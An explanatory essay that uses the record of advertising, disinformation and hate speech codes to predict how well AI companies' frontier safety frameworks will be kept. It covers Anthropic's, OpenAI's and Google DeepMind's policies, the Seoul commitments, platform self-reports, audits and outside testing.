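# What the record of industry content codes predicts about frontier AI safety frameworks

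## Industry codes and AI safety frameworks: the background

An industry code is a written set of conduct rules that companies in one line of business agree to follow. Film studios and advertisers wrote such codes before the internet, and video game makers and online platforms have written them since, often while lawmakers were considering rules. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have been publishing related documents called frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on how each company assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. These frameworks are only a few years old, so the decades of results from older codes are an obvious place to look for clues about how AI companies will behave.

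### Codes and the law behind them

British advertising has an example of each legal arrangement. The industry writes the Advertising Codes and pays for the system. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), an independent body that the industry set up, investigates complaints and decides whether an advertiser must change or withdraw an ad.

Self-regulation means that companies write, monitor and enforce their own rules, with no legal duty to follow them. Britain regulates ads outside television and radio this way, including posters and online ads, according to *Self-regulation and co-regulation* by the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). Co-regulation means that companies write or help write the rules, and a public authority approves, audits or enforces them. Britain has regulated television and radio ads this way since November 2004, when Ofcom, the communications regulator, contracted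 out their day-to-day regulation to the ASA. An industry committee writes the broadcast code, but Ofcom must approve major changes and monitors the ASA's performance.

A legal backstop is a public power to punish a breach, or to impose rules if the companies' own rules fail. The ASA uses the phrase for Trading Standards, the consumer protection service to which it can refer advertisers who refuse to comply, and for Ofcom in broadcast advertising. It rarely refers anyone to either, perhaps because the threat makes advertisers give in early, or perhaps because the ASA seldom makes the threat.

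The poster and online half of the system is also less voluntary than the definition suggests. Misleading advertising is illegal in Britain whatever the industry's code says, and the code largely restates that law, so an advertiser who ignores the ASA may still face legal trouble. Many codes have some legal backing, and how much a code has may matter more than whether it is called voluntary.

### Why companies write codes

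The ASA acknowledges that advertisers added their own rules on top of the law partly "to make further laws unnecessary". It also gives three other reasons. Advertisers want consumers to trust advertising in general, and one misleading ad damages trust in the rest. They want a level playing field, because a firm that restrains itself alone can lose business to a rival that does not. The system also costs them less than going to court.

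Outsiders tend to stress that industries adopt codes to head off legislation. In *Social Media Companies Should Self-Regulate. Now*, Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie (2021) drew on research into television, films and video games to argue that effective self-regulation can benefit companies and society while holding off government regulators. Their longer paper from the same year, *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, also examined radio advertising and computerized airline reservations, where the worry was biased search results.

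If companies write a code mainly to stop a bill, their effort will probably fade once the bill fails. If they mainly fear being undercut by competitors, they have a reason to want real checks, at least on each other.

AI developers described their relationship to law quite differently from the advertisers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told governments at a British summit that such policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it" (Amodei 2023, *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). He was speaking to regulators, so the remark is weak evidence of how a company will act when a particular bill threatens its business. Anthropic also had more familiar motives. It reassured customers that its policy would not disrupt its products, and likened the policy to the safety testing of cars and aircraft before sale. It also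 hoped that rivals would adopt the same standard and compete on safety, in a "race to the top".

### The if-then form

Most frontier safety frameworks rest on a conditional promise that if a model can do X, protection Y must be in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained these "if-then commitments" with a worked example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

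A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger protections. In Karnofsky's example, the feared capability is expert advice on chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it could coach someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise, to a substantial chance (say, more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then release the model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development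 when warning signs appear.

The ideal test of whether a model has reached the threshold would give novices the model and basic equipment, give a control group everything except the model, and see who could make a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does worse on these than a person working without AI is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, so the tests are useful for clearing weak models. They are much less useful for judging strong ones, since a model that does well might be dangerous or might only be good at answering test questions. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, meaning that the developer acts when tests suggest that the threshold is near, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

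The safeguards need testing too. A group called a "red team" tries to get the dangerous advice out of the model, and the safeguards pass only if the team fails.

An if-then commitment needs three parts: a trigger, verification and escalation. The trigger is the event, measurement or date that brings a duty into force. Verification is how someone checks whether the developer met the duty. Escalation is the steps that follow when a model crosses a threshold, a safeguard is missing or a company breaks its commitment. An ordinary industry code needs the same parts, which makes it possible to compare the two.

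Conditional commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about AI can accept the same text. People who expect dangerous models soon expect the protections soon, while those who think the danger is remote expect little more than some testing. But a company can therefore sign long before the promise requires much of it, so a signature alone is poor evidence that the company will accept a delay when one is required.

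Competition makes that harder. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published under the nonprofit's earlier name, ARC Evals, warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue if rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to stop them, provided it told its staff, its board and state authorities explicitly that its own work was no longer safe. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its implied promise to pause. It argued that some protections make sense only if competitors match them, which resembles the advertisers' argument for a level playing field, though much more is at stake. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Karnofsky led the rewrite.

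### From Anthropic's policy to the Seoul commitments

ARC Evals originated the idea, and Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2, meaning that they might give dangerous information, but that it was too unreliable to be useful or no better than what a search engine could provide. Level 3 would cover models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomy. Anthropic had not yet written the protections for level 4, but promised to do so before it reached level 3.

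Governments were involved almost from the start. Before its November 2023 summit, the UK government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Its *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) listed possible practices, including setting risk thresholds in advance and preparing to pause if the agreed protections were missing. The government stressed that none of these were mandatory.

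OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which rated models from "low" to "critical" on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The company would release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that scored "high" or below.

Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm, and "early warning" tests to detect when a model was approaching one. Google DeepMind's commitments on how it would respond were looser than those of the other two companies. The Carnegie Endowment paper noted that Google DeepMind did not specify which protections each level required, and would instead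 decide case by case.

Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a common set of promises from sixteen companies. The signatories, meaning companies that formally signed up, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each would:

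- assess the risks of its frontier models across their life cycle, including before release;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it chose them;
- describe how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached them;
- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds;
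- assign internal responsibility for all this, and be publicly transparent about it, with exceptions for information that was risky or commercially sensitive to share.

The promise not to build or release a model is remarkable for a company to sign, but the surrounding clauses weaken it. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". Each must explain how outsiders are involved in assessing its risks and its adherence, "if at all", so a company that involved nobody could comply by saying so. The text names no inspector and no penalty. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

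The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the nonprofit METR, counted four further signatories and twelve companies with published policies. All twelve policies covered safeguards on release and some form of accountability. Nine had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development. By then California had passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The frameworks began as self-regulation, with governments as hosts, and have moved some way towards co-regulation.

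### Compliance, and whether it helps

Procedural compliance means doing the required paperwork or process, such as publishing a report on time. Substantive compliance means changing the conduct the rule was meant to change. Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under its own policy is a small illustration. The company had finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model reason step by step.

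The late tests broke procedure but probably did no harm, since Anthropic said the extra days made the tests better. The weak tests are more worrying, because a test that understates a model's ability can fail to trigger safeguards the model needs, and a company could run such tests on schedule for years. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk, but it was assessing its own work. It also lengthened the testing interval to six months, which would have made the late tests compliant.

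Whether harm fell is a separate question from both. Every signatory could keep every promise, and a company that never signed could still cause a disaster. Harm could also fall for reasons unrelated to the frameworks. For example, the Carnegie paper says that restrictions on DNA synthesis might make some weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice.

For catastrophic risks, harm is also a poor measure in practice of whether the frameworks work. An advertising regulator can count misleading ads each year, but ten years without an AI-assisted biological attack would be equally consistent with the frameworks having worked and with nobody competent having tried. In the near term, most evidence about the frameworks will therefore be about compliance.

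### What would count as a correct prediction

The record of past codes is useful for conditional predictions about a new one. If companies usually complied in substance with codes that had a certain feature, such as an outside inspector, then frameworks with that feature should do better than frameworks without it.

A prediction about AI safety frameworks needs to name the promise, the kind of compliance and a date, and someone other than the company must be able to check it. The British government's 2023 guidance recommended defining risk thresholds so that multiple observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. Observers should likewise be able to agree on whether a prediction came true. "AI companies will take safety seriously" is too vague for that. "Most signatories will publish a framework, but fewer than half will let an outsider decide whether a model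 has crossed a threshold" would be specific enough with a date added, even if it turned out to be false.

Compliance is harder to score when companies can revise their commitments. Anthropic put eight versions of its policy into effect between September 2023 and May 2026. A company that can amend a commitment before it applies never has to break it, so a perfect compliance record could come from commitments that keep getting easier to meet. The scoring therefore has to count a weakened commitment as a separate outcome.

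Someone who had never read an industry code would probably expect companies to publish documents readily and to resist delaying a profitable product. The history of codes is worth consulting only if it improves on that guess by identifying the arrangements under which companies took expensive steps anyway.

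## Disinformation codes: companies reporting on themselves

Large online platforms have reported on their own conduct under the European Union's disinformation code since 2019. The code later became much more precise and then gained some legal force. The more precise wording made gaps in the companies' reports easier to find, but the gaps remained. Shortly before the code gained legal force, the companies withdrew from almost a third of their commitments.

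### The 2018 code and its reviewers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, initiated the code, and platforms and advertising associations signed it in 2018. They promised, among other things, to cut off advertising money to sites that spread disinformation, label political ads, act against fake accounts and help researchers. Compliance was verified mainly through the companies' own reports. The largest platforms reported monthly before the 2019 European Parliament elections and wrote a self-assessment afterwards.

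Public bodies soon criticised this. In 2020 the European Regulators Group for Audiovisual Media Services (ERGA), a group of national media regulators, complained that the companies gave too little country-level data for a national regulator to check anything. The Commission's own assessment that year found that companies applied the code unevenly and lacked common definitions. In 2021 the European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending and policy, concluded that the code had not made platforms accountable. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) summarises the early reviews as finding the commitments vague and incomplete, with no measurable objectives and no independent verification of platforms' claims.

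The signatories and the Commission responded with a much longer text in 2022. Its 44 commitments were divided into 128 measures, most of which had one or more reporting elements. These were either questions to answer in words or figures to supply. Commitment 27, for example, was about giving vetted researchers access to data through an independent body. Its four measures covered helping to set up the body, funding it, sharing data through it, and running pilot projects in the meantime. A company had to disclose its funding for the body and report how many research projects received data. Representatives of ERGA developed a common reporting template in consultation with the signatories, and the largest platforms had to fill it in every six months.

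This dealt with most of the complaints about vagueness but not the complaint about verification, because the companies still wrote their own reports and nobody had a clear duty to check them. Each company could also choose which measures to sign up to.

### What the first detailed reports contained

The platforms' first reports under the new text, published in early 2023, ran to 859 pages. Mündges and Park organised a group of academics to grade the reports measure by measure. Two coders worked separately on each section, and the lead authors settled disagreements. The coders recorded whether the written answers and the figures were complete, then gave each response 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good). The numerical results cover the six sections on conduct and leave out the three on running the code.

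| Company | Measures with incomplete written answers | Measures with missing or unsuitable figures | Average score (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

The percentages look worse than the scores partly because an answer counted as incomplete if it missed even one aspect of a multi-part question. Even so, an average of "adequate" is not impressive for companies that had helped to write the questions.

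Some of the written answers did not give the information requested. Where the template called for tools that improve users' media literacy, Instagram described a campaign teaching young people about privacy settings and screen time. The fact-checking commitment concerned Europe, but Google reported its support for European fact-checkers together with its payments to the international fact-checking community, so readers could not tell how much went to Europe.

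The figures had subtler problems. The template listed twelve manipulative tactics, such as fake accounts and fake followers, and companies were supposed to report what they had done about each. Microsoft gave data on four and said it could not compute the other eight, although most of them are possible on LinkedIn and other companies had reported on some. For fake followers, it counted the fake accounts that had followed somebody. One fake account can follow hundreds of profiles, so Microsoft probably undercounted seriously. TikTok reported that fake accounts amounted to 0.0067 percent of its monthly active users. Meta's estimate for its own platforms was around 5 percent, roughly 750 times as high. TikTok may have counted something different or been wrong, but outsiders could not tell from the report.

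Companies scored lowest where the code required them to cooperate with outsiders. Their responses averaged 1.6 on helping researchers and 1.7 on working with fact-checkers. Political advertising scored highest, at 2.2, but three of the five companies had opted out of most of that section because they banned political ads. The study did not test whether the bans worked, and earlier research had found weaknesses in TikTok's enforcement.

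All of this measures procedural compliance. Mündges and Park checked whether companies had answered the questions, but did not systematically check whether the answers were true. The code was supposed to provide a better test through "structural indicators" of how much disinformation was circulating on each platform. The signatories were due to publish a first set within nine months of signing, but missed the deadline. A pilot by the company TrustLab covered only three countries and measured what users find when they search for false claims, whereas most people see them in a personalised feed.

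Twitter's report consisted largely of blank sections and text that seemed to come from its website. The company, by then owned by Elon Musk, left the code in May 2023. The code set no penalty for a bad report or for leaving. The company, since renamed X, still had legal duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest services to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Act in December 2023, partly over its measures against information manipulation.

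### A second look in 2024

The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, assessed the companies' reports for January to June 2024 in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025). Two reviewers per service graded seven services on eight commitments and looked for outside evidence of what the companies claimed. The network also surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries on how useful the companies' efforts were.

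Its summary rates four companies on each commitment. Of the 32 ratings, four are "high", sixteen "partial" and twelve "low". Microsoft received eight of the twelve lows, though the authors say its result should be read in light of its services' particular risks. One of the highs, for TikTok's media literacy work, is only "partial" in the detailed chapter. Companies again described programmes but gave little data on who used them or whether they changed anything. TikTok was a limited exception, since it published how often users cancelled a share after seeing a warning label.

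The study used a different scale from the 2023 one and covered fewer commitments, so comparing the two does not show whether reporting had improved. The quality of a company's reporting did not always match the experts' view of its support for research. TikTok rated "high" on reporting about data access, yet the experts called its support for research "poor". Meta's reporting on data access was "partial", and it had shut down CrowdTangle, a tool researchers relied on, but the experts rated its research support "excellent". Few respondents had dealt with some of these companies. They reported 17 research collaborations with Meta and two with TikTok, so individual ratings should not carry much weight. Together, the ratings do suggest that a well-completed report is an unreliable guide to the support outside researchers get.

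### What the companies dropped before the law arrived

The drafters had always meant the 2022 code to become a "code of conduct" under the DSA, which would require a yearly independent audit of each signatory's commitments. In January 2025, as the conversion approached, the Commission published updated lists of the measures each platform had signed up to.

Democracy Reporting International, an NGO that has signed the code, compared these lists with those of 2022. Its *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* reports that the average number of measures a service subscribed to fell from 78 to 53, out of 132 by the NGO's count. The table totals subscriptions across eleven services, using figures from the NGO's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025).

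| Section of the code | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working with fact-checkers | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Helping researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Ad placement | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Helping users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Monitoring of the code | 145 | 111 | −23% |
| Acting against manipulation | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Transparency website | 154 | 139 | −10% |
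| Joint task-force | 66 | 63 | −5% |
| All sections | 855 | 586 | −31% |

Subscriptions to the six sections about conduct fell by 44 percent, while those to the three sections about running the code (monitoring, the website and the task-force) fell by 14 percent. By 2025 more than half of what the platforms still promised concerned running the code. Commitments to act against fake accounts and similar manipulation mostly survived, perhaps because platforms have commercial reasons to do this anyway.

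Google Search, YouTube, LinkedIn and Bing left the fact-checking chapter entirely. Every platform dropped Commitment 27, on the independent body for researchers. Meta, which had just announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States, kept nearly all its fact-checking measures but said it would keep them under review. TikTok kept some on condition that similar services did the same, so a competitor's refusal could release it from its promise. Advertisers had made the same level-playing-field argument.

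The companies had some reasonable excuses. A platform that bans political ads has little use for rules on labelling them, although it could still report on how it enforces the ban. Excluding political advertising reduces the overall cut only from 31 to 28 percent. Commitment 27 also overlapped with the DSA, which gives national regulators a role in vetting researchers. LinkedIn said it left the fact-checking chapter because the measures were out of proportion to its risks. That is harder to accept, because its own 2024 risk assessment had rated the risk of election misinformation as "high".

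The timing of the retreat is consistent with the law having caused it, but a new American administration hostile to European platform rules was taking office in the same month, and the companies may have been responding to that. The best evidence for the law's influence is LinkedIn's explanation for dropping several measures on helping users. The company cited "auditing challenges" and complained that terms such as "media literacy" were too open to interpretation. Vague terms are a bigger problem for a company when an auditor judges its compliance than when it judges its own. Microsoft Advertising also dropped a measure giving outside auditors access to verify its reports. Audits were probably part of the reason for the retreat, but the evidence doesn't show that they were the only one.

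### Recognition, and the first reports and audits since

The Commission endorsed the code in February 2025, and its new status took effect on 1 July. Signing remained voluntary. Digital Journal quoted an EU official as saying of Meta that "we cannot force them to stay", and another official told Euronews (2025) that signing would not create a presumption of innocence. The code has legal force only indirectly. The Commission can use it as a benchmark when judging whether a platform has reduced its risks as the DSA requires, and can fine a platform that has not. A company that stays out, or drops a measure, should be able to show that its alternative works as well. The code's effect therefore depends largely on how hard the Commission presses companies about these alternatives.

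In a discouraging early case, Google announced in June 2025, weeks before the code's new status began, that it would remove fact-check summaries from its search results. By Google's own figures, cited in EFCSN's *Report September 2025* (2025), the feature had produced over 120 million views of fact-checks every six months in the EU. EFCSN, the European network of fact-checking organisations, said that, to its knowledge, Google had not told the code's task-force. Google Search had already left the code's fact-checking chapter, so removing the feature would not break any promise in that chapter.

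The platforms published their first reports under the new status in March 2026, covering July to December 2025. Some entries are thin. Under the commitment to keep advertising money away from disinformation, LinkedIn's *Report March 2026* (2026) lists one measure, and LinkedIn answered "No" when asked whether it had done anything new. Under the commitment to deliver reports to the Commission, Google answered "Yes" to the same question and listed the delivery of its seventh report as the new step. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* notes that the Commission's announcement described what the reports covered but did not judge whether the companies had done enough.

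Audits could have more effect than the companies' own reports, because an auditor can ask to see the evidence behind a figure. The disinformation code was first included in audits in the 2025–2026 cycle, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The EU's separate code on hate speech was audited earlier. Five of its seven large signatories included it in their 2025 audit reports, while TikTok left it out and X did not report on individual commitments. Auditors made specific recommendations on two of Google's hate speech commitments, and the company had to respond to them (Google, 2025).

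It is too early to give a pass rate for the disinformation code. Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) notes that on 1 December 2026 platforms had still not published all of that year's risk and audit documents. Audits of other DSA duties offer some hints. The audit firm FTI Consulting rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, after rejecting its reasons for not checking all users' ages. Evidently an auditor can find against the company that hired it, and the company can carry on anyway. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X hired another firm, BDO, after FTI gave it unusually critical opinions.

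Even a rigorous audit covers only the commitments a company has retained, so LinkedIn cannot fail one on the fact-checking measures it abandoned. A high pass rate in the first round might mean that the companies had improved, or that they had dropped the commitments they expected to fail.

### Australia's code and the bill that failed

Australia tried a similar code without an equivalent law behind it. DIGI, an association of technology companies, launched it in February 2021 after the government asked the industry to write one. Signatories had to take steps against harmful disinformation and misinformation and publish a yearly report, but they could choose among the other commitments.

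Later that year DIGI added a public complaints process. People could use it to allege that a signatory had broken the code, but not to dispute an individual post. A committee with independent members would rule on serious cases. DIGI also appointed an independent reviewer for the yearly reports. On paper, the Australian code now had a clearer escalation step than the European code had in 2022.

The important test came in 2023, when Reset.Tech Australia, a campaign group, complained that X had removed the option for users to report political misinformation shortly before a national referendum. X did not cooperate with the committee, which found a serious breach and that November withdrew the company's signatory status, the heaviest penalty available. The process worked as designed, but the penalty also freed a company that did not want to engage from the code's reporting duty. X had left the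 European code by choice six months earlier, with much the same result, except that in Europe it was still subject to the DSA.

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the media regulator, reviewed the code repeatedly from 2021. It objected that the code covered only "serious and imminent" threats of harm, which could exclude falsehoods that do damage slowly. DIGI changed the wording to "serious and credible" in 2022. ACMA had less success in getting better data. It kept finding that the companies' reports lacked consistent, Australia-specific measures of whether their efforts worked, and it had no power to demand them. Companies may find it much harder to produce revealing figures every year than to change a definition.

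A 2024 bill would have let ACMA collect information from platforms, approve enforceable codes and impose its own standards if those failed. Opponents saw it as a threat to free speech, and the government abandoned it in November 2024 because it could not get the votes in the Senate. The industry had adopted its code under the threat of legislation, and the code stayed voluntary after the bill failed. DIGI continued to manage it, while ACMA monitored it but could not compel platforms to act.

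### Were the codes worth having?

Defenders can point to information in the code's reports that would not otherwise exist. Under the DSA, researchers may apply to large platforms for access to public data. According to Democracy Reporting International, the code's reports were the only source of figures on how many applications each platform received and how many it approved. The common template also let readers compare platforms. TikTok's implausible count of fake accounts stood out because readers could compare it with a competitor's estimate.

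The codes can also reach further than the law. WhatsApp and Messenger accepted measures such as limits on forwarding messages, although Democracy Reporting International considered both services to be outside the DSA's scope in principle. The European code also gave regulators a draft of 128 measures, which is a more useful starting point for an inspector than a very abstract legal duty to reduce "systemic risk" alone. EFCSN still called the code "fit for purpose" in September 2025, after the withdrawals, because platforms, officials, academics and fact-checkers had all agreed to it. Democracy Reporting International and EFCSN both have a stake in the code as signatories, and EFCSN's members benefit when platforms pay for fact-checking. But both were also among the harshest critics of the companies' conduct, which makes their defence of the code more credible.

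EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research group that studies disinformation, thinks the code took up effort that should have gone into enforcing the DSA. It mainly objects that the code never defined success. Companies count labels, deleted posts and banned accounts, which measure activity. Stopping ten harmful incidents is an excellent result if only ten would otherwise have occurred but a poor one if there would have been a hundred, and companies don't report that total. The group also argues that a company can take part, claim credit and still fail to reduce the risk, and that there is little anyone can do about it under the code itself.

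The missed structural indicators strongly support that objection, since they were included in the code to supply the missing number. The defenders have a better case on disclosure. Even poor reports gave outsiders something to check, and the detailed template let them show how poor the reports were. The European code has a more mixed record as a draft for law, because the companies could still choose which parts of the draft would apply to them, and did so just before an auditor was due to arrive.

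## Online safety codes: outside tests and a regulator that can refuse

The EU's code on illegal hate speech had an outside check, which its disinformation code lacked. For about six weeks in most years, anti-racism groups and other outsiders reported posts to the platforms and counted the responses. The platforms improved quickly for three years and then got worse, and nobody punished them for it. Australia's online safety codes are backed by a regulator who can reject an industry draft and write binding rules herself, as she did for two parts of the industry after rejecting their drafts in 2023.

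### A promise that outsiders could count

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed the hate speech code with the European Commission in May 2016. They promised to review most valid notices of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove the reported posts "if necessary". Their staff would judge each post against the company's rules and, where necessary, against national laws on racist and xenophobic speech.

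The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2016) describes the first test. Twelve organisations looked for posts that they considered illegal under national law and reported them to the platforms. Some reported as ordinary users and others as "trusted flaggers", a status that platforms give to selected organisations along with a special reporting channel. The organisations recorded how quickly the platform reviewed each post and whether it took the post down. The Commission published the results for each platform, which could not improve its score by leaving a section of a report blank.

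The table gives the results of all seven rounds. The last column shows how many percentage points higher platforms' removal rate was for posts that trusted flaggers reported.

| Test period | Notices | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed | Trusted flaggers' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Nov 2016 | 600 | 40% | 28.2% | not given |
| Mar–May 2017 | 2,575 | 51.4% | 59.1% | 9.1 |
| Nov–Dec 2017 | 2,982 | 81.7% | 70% | 10.5 |
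| Nov–Dec 2018 | 4,392 | 88.9% | 71.7% | 4.8 |
| Nov–Dec 2019 | 4,364 | 90.4% | 71% | 16.2 |
| Mar–Apr 2021 | 4,543 | 81% | 62.5% | 13.5 |
| Mar–May 2022 | 3,634 | 64.4% | 63.6% | 25.4 |

### Why the figures rose

The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019) gave the code much of the credit. Companies had rewritten their rules, made reporting easier and hired many more reviewers. By 2019 Facebook had about 15,000 people reviewing content, and YouTube had 46 trusted flaggers specialising in hate speech, up from 10 in 2016.

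Facebook's reviewers handled all kinds of content worldwide, though, so a European hate speech code was probably not the main reason for hiring them. Germany had also passed a law in 2017 that threatened platforms with heavy fines for leaving illegal posts up, but removals rose steeply outside Germany too. In Spain, the removal rate went from 17 percent in the spring of 2017 to 74 percent at the end of the year.

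Publishing results by company may have helped. In the European Commission's 2017 factsheet, Twitter came last, reviewing only 39 percent of notices within a day. By the January 2018 factsheet, it had reached 80 percent and overtaken YouTube. The Commission's 2019 factsheet was headlined "Fourth evaluation confirms self-regulation works".

The claim was reasonable at that point because the companies were doing something they had not done before, and outsiders had measured it.

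### Why they fell

The claim looked much worse by 2022, when the share of notices reviewed within a day was 26 points lower than in the 2019 test. The European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022) called this a "slowdown in progress", which understates the decline.

Facebook, which received the most notices, fell from 96 percent to 64 percent. Twitter fell to 54 percent, and Elon Musk's takeover can't explain the drop because it came five months after the 2022 test ended. TikTok improved to 92 percent over the same period, so fast review was evidently still possible. The figures were worse in 2022 than in 2021, which casts doubt on some testers' explanation that the pandemic had distracted the platforms.

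Instagram told at least three groups that it would not review their reports because it had too many, according to *Monitoring Report 2022* (Schoorl and Feijoo, 2022). The groups had to report again as trusted flaggers to get a review.

The code also gave companies little reason to stay at 90 percent. They had promised only to review a majority of notices in time, so the European Commission's *7th evaluation of the Code of Conduct* (2022) could accurately describe every company as "on target", even though Facebook had fallen 32 points. Nobody raised the target, which was demanding in 2016 but very easy by 2019.

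The removal rate probably started to fall earlier than it appears from the headline figures. According to the European Commission's *5th evaluation of the Code of Conduct* (2020), one Lithuanian group sent 1,002 of the 4,364 notices in the 2019 test, and platforms removed 94 percent of the posts reported from Lithuania. Without Lithuania, the removal rate works out at about 70 percent in 2018, 64 percent in 2019 and 60 percent in 2021.

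Between 2018 and 2022, the removal rate for posts calling for murder or violence fell from 85.5 to 69.6 percent, while the rate for posts that used defamatory words or pictures stayed at about 59 percent. The decline seems to have been in the clearest cases, which doesn't fit well with the explanation that platforms had become more careful about borderline speech. The comparison is rough because the testers reported different posts each year.

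### Did ordinary users get the same treatment?

By 2022, the removal rate for posts reported by trusted flaggers was 25 percentage points higher than for posts reported by ordinary users. The gap may understate the trusted flaggers' advantage, because the testers often reported a post as ordinary users first and used the trusted channel only if the platform left it up.

Spain's official monitoring shows a similar pattern. Digital Watch's *Spain reports higher removal of online hate speech content* (2026) gives a removal rate of 65 percent for May 2026, of which trusted flaggers accounted for 53 percentage points and ordinary reports for 12.

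The testers were also unusual as "ordinary" users, because they knew the law and worked for organisations that regularly report hate speech. A member of the public who sends an angry, badly explained notice probably gets worse results than any in the table.

European averages also hid big national differences. In one set of independent tests in 2020, platforms assessed 98 percent of the posts reported in Estonia and Slovakia, but 2 percent of those in Romania.

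### Were the removals correct?

The test was not designed to measure whether platforms also removed lawful posts. The groups reported only posts they believed were illegal, so a platform that deleted everything anyone complained about would have scored 100 percent. No court checked the groups' judgement.

In 2022 Facebook disagreed with the groups' judgements in 15.5 percent of cases and Instagram in 16.4 percent, but YouTube in only 3 percent. The Commission sensibly considered a removal rate of about 70 percent satisfactory, because the line between illegal hatred and protected speech is hard to draw. But this means that nobody knew what the right removal rate was. The review rate is easier to interpret, since a company can review a notice promptly whatever it then decides.

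A little evidence on mistaken removals comes from outside the test. In the first three months of 2019, Facebook received 1.1 million appeals against its hate speech decisions and restored 130,000 posts. Facebook was reviewing its own decisions, and many people whose posts it wrongly removed presumably never appealed.

### Did the companies know when they were being tested?

Companies probably knew when they were being tested. The Commission did not tell them the exact dates but gave them a rough period, and several testers thought that companies could spot the unusual pattern of reports. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) quotes one participant as saying of the companies' European headquarters that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the test. A Commission official accepted that companies were likely aware of the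 tests but doubted that this changed how they handled hate speech.

Groups of testers ran "shadow" tests outside the official period as a check. In 2021 the shadow test began five days after the official test ended, and five organisations sent 658 notices. *First Shadow Monitoring Report 2021* (Feijoo and Berecz, 2021) found that the share of notices platforms reviewed within 24 hours was almost 13 percentage points lower than in the same countries during the official test. The removal rate hardly changed, at 60.5 percent in the shadow test against 62.8 percent in the official one.

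The next year's shadow test had a more striking result for YouTube, which removed only 37 percent of reported posts, compared with 92 percent in the matching official data, and did not respond to any notices. Instagram, however, reviewed posts faster after the official test ended. *Final Shadow Monitoring Report 2022* (Schoorl and Feijoo, 2022) covered only 269 notices across five platforms, so the figures for any one company are uncertain.

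Michalon compared official and shadow results from an earlier project, covering 2018 to 2020, and also found that platforms were usually faster in the official tests. Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that the official figures overstated how fast the companies were, though the evidence on removals is weaker.

Testers also got around the problem by testing continuously. SafeNet, an EU-funded project, did this from 2023. It collected between 1,700 and 7,200 cases per platform and found that most platforms fell well short of their commitments. Unannounced or continuous testing costs more than a six-week exercise, but it is much harder for a company to prepare for.

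### The revised code and its first test

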